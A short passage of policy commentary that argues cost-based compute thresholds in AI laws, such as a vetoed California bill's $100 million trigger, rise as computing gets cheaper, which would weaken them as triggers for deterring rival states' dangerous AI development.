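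An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, that sum buys more operations, so the effective compute threshold would have risen automatically. A rising threshold suits a law meant to spare small companies, but it would be a serious flaw in a deterrence trigger, because a rival that developed a dangerous ability cheaply would never cross it.

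Raising a domestic threshold could also make threats against other states less convincing. If the United States or the European Union decided that training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP had become too ordinary to regulate, it would have trouble persuading China that a Chinese run of the same size justified sabotage.
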